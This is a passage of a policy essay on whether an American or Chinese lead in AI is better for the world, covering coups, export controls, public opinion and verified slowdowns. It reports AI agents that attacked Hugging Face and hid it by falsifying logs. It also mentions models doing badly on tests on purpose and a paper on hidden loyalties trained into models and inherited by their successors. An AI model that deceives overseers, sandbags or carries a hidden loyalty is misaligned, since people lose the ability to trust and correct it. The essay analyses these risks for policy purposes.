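According to Wright, China hasn't launched a military assault on another country since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew a month later. Since then the United States has invaded Grenada, Panama and Iraq and bombed Serbia, all in violation of the UN Charter in his view. In Trump's second term it attacked Iran in June 2025 and invaded Venezuela in January 2026. When Wright was writing in February, American forces were gathering for another attack on Iran, which soon followed. He asks whether an extraterrestrial who had watched the Earth for fifty years would really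 conclude that China was the more dangerous country to trust with planet-wide power.

His account is too favorable to China. Chinese and Vietnamese troops kept fighting along their border through the 1980s. In 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in the South China Sea, and in 2020 at least 24 soldiers died in a fight on China's border with India. These conflicts were still much smaller than the Iraq war, which killed hundreds of thousands of people.

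A bigger difficulty is that for most of that period China couldn't have fought a large war far from home, so its restraint may reflect weakness more than intentions. Nobody has seen how a dominant China would behave. America came close to dominance in the years after the Soviet Union collapsed. It bombed Serbia without UN approval, though to stop atrocities in Kosovo, and it invaded Iraq over weapons that didn't exist. It also annexed no country, and its trade and protection helped many countries become rich. The record is mixed, and a count of illegal attacks leaves out the wars that American power deterred.

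Wright's comparison shows that good institutions at home don't guarantee good behaviour abroad. After the Snowden leak, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but it renewed a separate programme for collecting foreigners' messages. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Foreigners benefit when American voters tire of a war, as they did of the Iraq war, but only after much of the harm has been done.

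### Whether American power would stay accountable

The case for American leadership also assumes that elections and courts will keep constraining whoever controls the most powerful AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar challenge that assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue, as Amodei does about repression, that a few people could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers if AI can do those jobs.

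The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. An executive or a small group of engineers could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government then buys. If that model helps design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people inside a leading company could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might stop them.

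A coup could happen in the same ways in China, but a coup in the United States would end the accountable government that is the main reason for preferring American power, while China's government is already unaccountable. The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems to control weapons and run government offices, so an attempted coup could end with humans losing control of those systems.

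Davidson and colleagues describe a possible coup, and nobody has been found planning one. The United States also has some protection that a single national project would lack, because several companies compete at the frontier and each could expose or resist the others. The paper recommends training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several branches of government access to the strongest systems. These safeguards would take time to set up, and a government would make that harder if it rushed or gathered the best researchers into one secret programme to beat China.

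The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 67% of American adults distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies.

### The argument that a jealous party would be careful

Some people who fear losing control of AI more than they fear tyranny think a Chinese lead might be safer than it sounds. The Communist Party has much to fear from uncontrolled AI, so it might stop a reckless company sooner than the US government would, even if it cared only about itself.

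The Chinese Communist Party's leaders can respond to a danger from AI only if they hear about it in time. Late in 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new virus, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. An engineer who noticed something alarming at a Chinese laboratory would have to hope that the right official was listening, whereas an American engineer can go to a newspaper.

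The Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing control also gives it a strong reason to want AI that could watch everyone and obey every order. The Party might therefore forbid private companies to build superintelligence and then build it itself, believing that its own version was safe.

The formula shows how much safer a Chinese lead would have to be to make it the better choice. Suppose again that a good outcome is worth 100 under an American lead and 70 under a Chinese one, and that the chance of catastrophe under Chinese leadership is 5%. A Chinese lead is then worth 66.5, so it is preferable only if the chance of catastrophe under American leadership is above about 34%. Someone who thinks a good outcome under a Chinese lead would be only slightly worse, at 95, would prefer a Chinese lead once the American risk passed about 10%. The argument therefore appeals mainly to people who see little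 difference between the two governments, or who think American developers are very likely to lose control.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Foreigners who depend on American AI can lose access to it if the US government orders it. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

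The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Anthropic was defending its own product, so there is reason for some caution about its account of how serious the bypass was.

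The US government first let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, DW, 2026).

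The order did little practical damage, since Anthropic's other models stayed available and Americans lost access too. But it classified people by nationality rather than by what they were doing, so it treated a Canadian hospital the same as a hostile hacker. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A foreign government deciding whether to run its tax office on an American model now knows that Washington can withdraw the model in an afternoon.

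### Chinese models as the alternative

Open-weight models don't carry that risk once someone has downloaded them, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Singapore's national AI programme had built its Southeast Asian language model on Meta's Llama, but in late 2025 it based a new version on Alibaba's Qwen. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people elsewhere.

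Chinese open-weight models give evasive or distorted answers on subjects that Beijing censors, and DeepSeek's did badly in American tests of safeguards. People who use a Chinese company's app instead of running the model themselves also send their data to China. But a company in Nairobi that wants to sort invoices in Swahili may care more about a low price and the freedom to adapt the model.

Chinese developers might stop giving away their best models if they took the lead. Giving models away makes most sense for a company that is behind, because it wins users who would otherwise pay the leader. Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest models private. If other Chinese developers did the same after moving ahead, the rest of the world would depend on Beijing as it now depends on Washington. Poorer countries therefore gain from having a Chinese competitor close behind, but they wouldn't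 necessarily gain from a Chinese victory.

### Who gets the gains

Even free models leave out many people. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. World Bank researchers found that low-income countries, home to about 9% of the world's people, produced less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic in early 2024. Middle-income countries produced more than half, so AI had spread well beyond rich countries but had barely reached the poorest. Microsoft estimates that about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used AI in the second half of 2025, against 14% in the "Global South", a slightly wider gap than in the first half of the year.

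Income could follow the same pattern. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses a model of the world economy to estimate that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Rich countries have more office work that AI can help with, better infrastructure and skills, and easier access to chips and data. Improving infrastructure and access in poorer countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

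Everyone could still end up better off. If AI hypothetically raised incomes by 10% in rich countries and 4% in poor ones, the world would become more unequal, but the poor countries' gain may matter more for human welfare, since an extra dollar does more for a poor person. Some countries could end up poorer, however, for example if AI takes over the call-centre and clerical work that the Philippines and India sell to richer countries.

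In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 51% of American adults said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% said it would narrow it.

Nordhaus's finding that customers keep most of the gains from innovation is some reason for hope, but it comes from the American economy, where people can usually buy what companies invent. People who can't afford those inventions need someone else to pay for them, and the United States has sometimes done so on a huge scale. Its government credits PEPFAR, the programme against HIV and AIDS that President George W. Bush began in 2003, with saving about 25 million lives. Yet in 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had delivered much of that help, and cut foreign aid sharply. An American lead could pay for generous aid, but whether it did would depend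 on who was in office.

A longer lead or faster frontier research would not remove most of these obstacles. A clinic without reliable electricity gains nothing from a better model. Cheap power, a phone connection and a small model in the local language would help it more, and none of these depends on which country is ahead.

### What people abroad think

Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they trusted three powers to regulate AI effectively. The figures, from its report *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), are medians across those countries.

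| Regulator | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust varied widely between countries, which the medians don't show. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most European publics did not trust it. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 7% of Japanese did. The EU's first place doesn't depend only on Europeans, since the median outside the EU was still 48%. But a regulator with few frontier developers of its own to protect is easier to trust, and few respondents will have compared the three sets of rules.

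American standing has fallen since then. Pew Research Center interviewed over 42,000 people in 36 countries between February and May for *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026). China was more popular than the United States in most of the countries and less popular in only six. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs at least a fair amount, while a median of 45% said the same of China.

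Respondents were still more likely to think that the American government respects its people's freedoms than to think the Chinese government does. But in Sweden, the share who think the American government does fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%. Trust in the two powers also varied by country. In the Philippines, whose ships Chinese vessels regularly confront at sea, 81% called the United States a reliable partner and 42% said so of China. In Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, 36% called the United States reliable and 84% said so of China.

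Much of the shift in how the world views the United States and China is about Trump. Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026) notes that the interviews overlapped with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. In most countries, people previously had more confidence in Biden than in Xi. Huang, in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, reads the results as an American decline more than a Chinese surge. A new president could reverse some of that decline. But such volatile opinion gives foreigners a reason to be wary, because an American advantage in AI could outlast the government they trusted with it.

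None of these surveys asked which country people would like to be ahead in AI. A poll by the London consultancy Public First came closer. In 11 of 15 countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States on AI, but China wasn't the country people trusted most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The majority view of who leads doesn't match the measurements, which is a reason not to read too much into popular opinion about AI.

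### Governments that want neither to dominate

Many governments are trying to avoid choosing sides. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies). The European Union plans to spend €20 billion on large AI data centres. India subsidises chips for its own developers, and Switzerland's public universities have released an open model and documented its training data.

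These projects are far too small to produce a third frontier power, but they can give a country a fallback and some staff who understand the AI it buys.

Poorer countries mostly lack even that, and few of them have a say in the rules. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, reported in 2025 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI with members from every region. In the General Assembly's February 2026 vote on the panel's 40 members, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and most American allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote shows how few governments think American leadership makes it unnecessary to give other countries a say. It doesn't prove that China would share power if it led, because supporting a UN panel requires little of Beijing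 and improves its image.

### A modest lead is not dominance

A close competitor limits what the leader in AI can demand from its customers. Suppose, for illustration, that the best American model is worth $100 a month per worker to a Kenyan bank, and a Chinese open model a few months behind is worth $90 and costs $5 to run. The bank can get $85 of value from the Chinese model, so the American company can charge at most $15. If the Chinese model were worth only $50, the American company could charge $55. With no competitor, it could charge nearly the full $100. The same limit applies to political demands. The US government can ask Kenya for a UN vote or a military base in return for access, and Kenya can refuse if it would lose only a slightly better model.

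If either country's lead is modest, much of the harm it could do to the rest of the world stays limited, and so does the difference between an American lead and a Chinese one. An American lead of several months still seems better for the world than a Chinese lead of the same length, because it makes an attack on Taiwan less tempting and leaves more of the most powerful AI where journalists and courts can examine it. Outside Asia, the advantage looks smaller than American officials assume. It is much harder to say whether an American lead is better than parity. Parity might restrain both governments, but it might also make developers less careful, as a close contest does in several models of racing.

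American dominance differs from a modest lead because other countries would have no one else to turn to and no way to push back. Suppose that, for people outside both countries, a modest American lead is worth 80. Dominance might be worth 90 under an accountable government, which could enforce safety rules everywhere and prevent wars, and 20 if a small group had seized control. Dominance would then be better than a modest lead only if the chance of a seizure were below one in seven. Someone who remembers the Iraq war might value even accountable dominance at 75, and would then prefer the modest lead however unlikely a seizure was.

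Chinese dominance would probably be worse than American dominance, because China's government already tolerates no opposition. But this justifies seeking American dominance only if one of the two countries is bound to dominate. People who expect recursive self-improvement to turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one may believe that. Those who do have the strongest reason to want the United States ahead, and also the strongest reason to bind American officials and executives with enforceable rules before the lead is so large that no one else can restrain them.

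## Whether the two countries can slow down together

A joint slowdown might protect the American lead with less risk than racing, if it is likely enough to be worth pursuing. The two governments have discussed AI several times since 2024 but have never agreed to slow its development.

### What the two governments have agreed

The first formal talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". 24 Chasa reported at the time that China officially described the exchange as constructive but also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

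The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side treated them as specialised work on AI risk, led by the National Security Council and the State Department. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change.

In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't rule out using AI in the warning systems that inform that decision, although people often describe it as keeping AI out of nuclear command. It also didn't provide for inspections.

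The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the September summit, they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which China listed in an eight-point consensus (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). The White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

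In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide. He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods, which would let each learn from the other without committing either to delay a model.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that they both favoured at least minimal safety measures for AI, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The same day, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he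 and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content, timing or enforcement (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, which goes well beyond nuclear weapons. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

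As reported by early December, none of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI, how much compute it may use or which models it may train. Trump says Xi will attend the December G20 summit in Miami (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw Miami as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on AI development for that meeting.

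### What an incident channel could do

A scholar at Tsinghua University, quoted in AI Safety in China, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A quick call over a hotline for AI incidents might prevent retaliation, even if both countries kept racing.

For the channel to work, each government must first learn about accidents itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to run the system. California already requires some reports, but companies send them to the state, not the federal government. Even an honest company may not know what happened, because AI agents can hide what they did, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face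 did by falsifying logs.

The two sides would also need to agree on what terms like "incident" and "loss of control" mean. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, has proposed shared terms for AI risks, and the Tsinghua scholar recommends a dialogue on terminology. She calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and favours narrow steps, such as exercises in which both countries rehearse their response to an AI emergency.

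### Who wants to slow down, and on what terms

Many people inside American AI companies want a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for one, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories, who included chief executives and chief scientists, soon numbered 1,224.

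In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi endorses the request and points out that they were asking for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

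Companies say they can't stop alone, a view that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a near-consensus among the people building American AI. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions (BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026)). Companies can make such a promise without having to act on it until someone can check what the others are doing, so better verification would also test whether they meant it.

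Beijing has objected more clearly to the American terms for a slowdown than to a slowdown itself. When a reporter asked about Amodei's September essay, which proposed pacing AI development globally while keeping chip controls, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what safety cooperation could look like while the United States restricts China's access to advanced compute. Guo's answer doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer without those restrictions.

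Trump refused more directly, saying after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead and intended to stay there, CBS News reported. He put the lead at a year or more, well above the five to eight months that tests suggest. His later talk of guardrails may mean he has changed his mind about safety rules, but he hasn't said he would accept a slower pace.

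### Choosing what to limit

Which country gains would depend on the kind of limit they choose. Suppose again that the best American model scores 100, the best Chinese model scores 95, and both sides improve by 10 points a year on their own, so China is six months behind. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 5 points, but China now needs a year to gain those points, so an apparently equal slowdown doubles the American lead in time.

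If they agree instead that nobody may build a model that scores above 100, China catches up in six months. Washington would prefer the equal slowdown and Beijing the fixed ceiling. They could compromise on a ceiling that rises by 5 points a year. The United States would stay at the ceiling while China kept gaining 10 points a year and caught up after one year. The United States would have to give up its lead, but both countries would have more time for safety, and China would avoid permanent second place, which Salib thinks Beijing would never accept.

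Test scores would make a poor legal limit because a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. Training compute is easier to measure. A treaty could forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold above which California's transparency law applies.

By Epoch AI's estimates, that limit would have stopped xAI's Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5, which scored higher with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used only about 4% of the limit. Developers also keep finding more efficient methods. If the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a fixed limit will allow a model that would originally have needed nine times the limit.

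Arms control ran into this problem in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both then deployed more missiles with several warheads each, which the agreement didn't limit. The freeze was still useful, but it limited launchers better than it limited the warheads each side feared. Negotiators on AI would have to lower the compute limit regularly, and each reduction could start a new argument about who gains.

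### Checking a training limit, step by step

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a language model built by DeepMind.) Simplified, his proposal works like this:

1. Chipmakers and owners keep a register of who has each advanced chip.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
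3. Developers keep a record of each large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer which training run produced them.
5. Inspectors check the developer's record by repeating short parts of the training, then add up how much compute the run used.

A fingerprint that doesn't match any declared run would be evidence of a secret one. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it used 0.1%, they would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures hold only if the logs still cover the period of the secret run and nobody has tampered with the chips.

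The register is a weak point because it would miss smuggled chips and could miss those that companies bought before it existed. Nvidia's new chips would be fairly easy to record, since they come from a few factories outside China. To record Huawei's chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, or at least reliable production figures. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign governments will find it harder to count them without the Chinese government's help.

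Governments and companies would also have to trust the equipment. Chinese officials already fear that American chips could contain hidden controls, and Americans would have similar doubts about Chinese logging software. Training records contain valuable secrets, so inspectors might have to check them in a secure facility that both sides trust. Nobody has shown that two hostile governments would accept such an arrangement.

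Power monitoring and visits to data centres could provide a separate check. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 of them for 100 days. The chips and their cooling draw roughly 40 megawatts, which leaves signs in electricity records and satellite images. A run the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's would need only about 1,200 chips and under two megawatts. That could easily go unnoticed inside an ordinary data centre, so power monitoring is best at detecting the largest runs.

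The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" most want to limit automated AI development, in which many copies of a finished model run experiments and write code. That limit would be even harder to verify. Inspectors could confirm that every new training run was within its limit and still not know that those copies were designing a much more efficient run. To detect that work, they would have to see what the models were doing, which means reading a company's most sensitive research.

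### Cheating, and countries outside the deal

An agreement to slow down can work even if cheating isn't detected immediately. If both countries have halved their pace and one secretly returns to full speed, it gains three months of normal progress if the other finds out after six months. China could shorten the American lead considerably by doing this, but it probably couldn't overtake the United States. If AI systems were recursively improving themselves, however, six months of undetected cheating could be decisive.

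If one country cheats, the obvious response is for the other to speed up too. That threat would be credible only if the other country's developers kept their chips and research teams ready. Detecting cheating quickly also reduces how much trust the deal requires. In the earlier stag hunt with a 30% risk of catastrophe, a country should hold back only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will too. If a fast response raises the payoff for a country whose rival cheats from 28 to 42 on the same invented scale, the required confidence falls to 41%.

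China may have more to fear from American cheating than the United States has from Chinese cheating. A slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less American work to follow, while a secret American project would start from the best models and have access to many more chips. Americans who call for inspections in China would therefore have to accept serious inspections at home.

The agreement would also have to cover companies that use compute abroad. CNA reports that the American rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies had been using American chips through data centres in third countries. A limit only on training inside China and the United States would still let companies train models in other countries.

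No third country is close to overtaking the United States or China, but a long pause could change that. If another country's developers were two years behind, they would still be a year behind after a one-year pause but could be ahead after a three-year one. The governments that control advanced chipmaking could deny those developers chips, but countries already worried about American and Chinese dominance might then see the pause agreement as a cartel.

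### The case that Beijing and Washington won't agree

Even if inspectors could check an agreement, the two governments might not make one. China wants relief from export controls, while Washington wants safety cooperation without easing them. The Los Angeles Times reports that China raised this dispute early in the Geneva talks, and the dispute has grown since. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill now before Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably cross a "red line" for Beijing.

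China's position in the race is another obstacle. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. China could also use its weaker position to win concessions, which the Los Angeles Times calls a familiar pattern in US-China diplomacy. The newspaper cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and cybersecurity talks under President Obama. Washington later thought the resulting agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, says the Trump administration should approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations" based on American interests.

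Sceptics also fear a secret programme. Matt Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community struggle to believe that China isn't focused on AGI, so some wonder about a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". There is a precedent for secret work under a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built an enormous weapons programme in violation of it. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments didn't learn the full extent of the programme until Soviet scientists defected.

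Domestic politics also makes an agreement less likely, and Trump might struggle to deliver what he promised even if he wanted to. His Treasury and Commerce departments disagree about selling chips to China, and the economist Guo Shan told CNA that Beijing doesn't know whom it can talk to. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the relationship to become more hostile once the new Congress meets in January. He also expects China to restrict exports of rare earths again, minerals that manufacturers need for electronics and magnets.

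Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Remler also says that some people at China's leading laboratories doubt they will ever catch their American competitors, partly because they lack compute. If Chinese leaders share that view, they would lose little from a joint slowdown, and it could protect them from American dominance. They have the most reason to refuse if they think they are about to catch up. The biological weapons case is an argument for inspections, and large training runs are easier to detect than small laboratories, though this difference shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

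The political objections are more convincing. A verified limit on frontier development within the next year looks unlikely, because neither government has proposed one and the tools to check compliance aren't ready. If Amodei is right that AI agents could do enormous damage within six to 12 months, a treaty would probably come too late. An agreement is therefore a poor plan to rely on alone, but it doesn't necessarily follow that faster American progress is the best alternative.

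### What the United States can do alone

The United States can reduce many of the dangers without Chinese consent, and some of the measures would also protect its lead.

| American step | Benefit if China does nothing | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Fewer states and criminals can steal dangerous models | Probably longer |
| Require companies to report incidents to Washington | Officials can respond to accidents sooner | Almost none |
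| Pay for safety and verification research | Developers everywhere can use the results | Small |
| Test finished models for 30 days before release | Companies can fix some dangers first | Up to 30 days shorter |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to build the next | Researchers get more time to study it | Possibly months shorter |
| Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | China's own chip production grows more slowly | Probably longer |

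The least demanding steps don't slow American developers much, so China doesn't have to match them. A compulsory wait between models would reduce the American lead more, so the US government could promise to shorten the wait if Chinese developers came too close to catching up.

A conditional promise by one country can sometimes lead to an agreement. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. They had already been negotiating for years, and atmospheric tests are easy to detect, so an American promise to limit automated AI research probably wouldn't work as quickly. But it would be much easier to reverse than a treaty, and it would show Beijing that Washington was willing to accept limits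 itself.

Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would make diplomacy harder. The United States could instead offer to hold off on new controls in return for a register of Chinese chips and some inspections. China might accept this more readily than an offer of more Nvidia H200 chips, which it has shown little interest in buying. The United States could still impose the controls later if China refused inspections or broke the deal.
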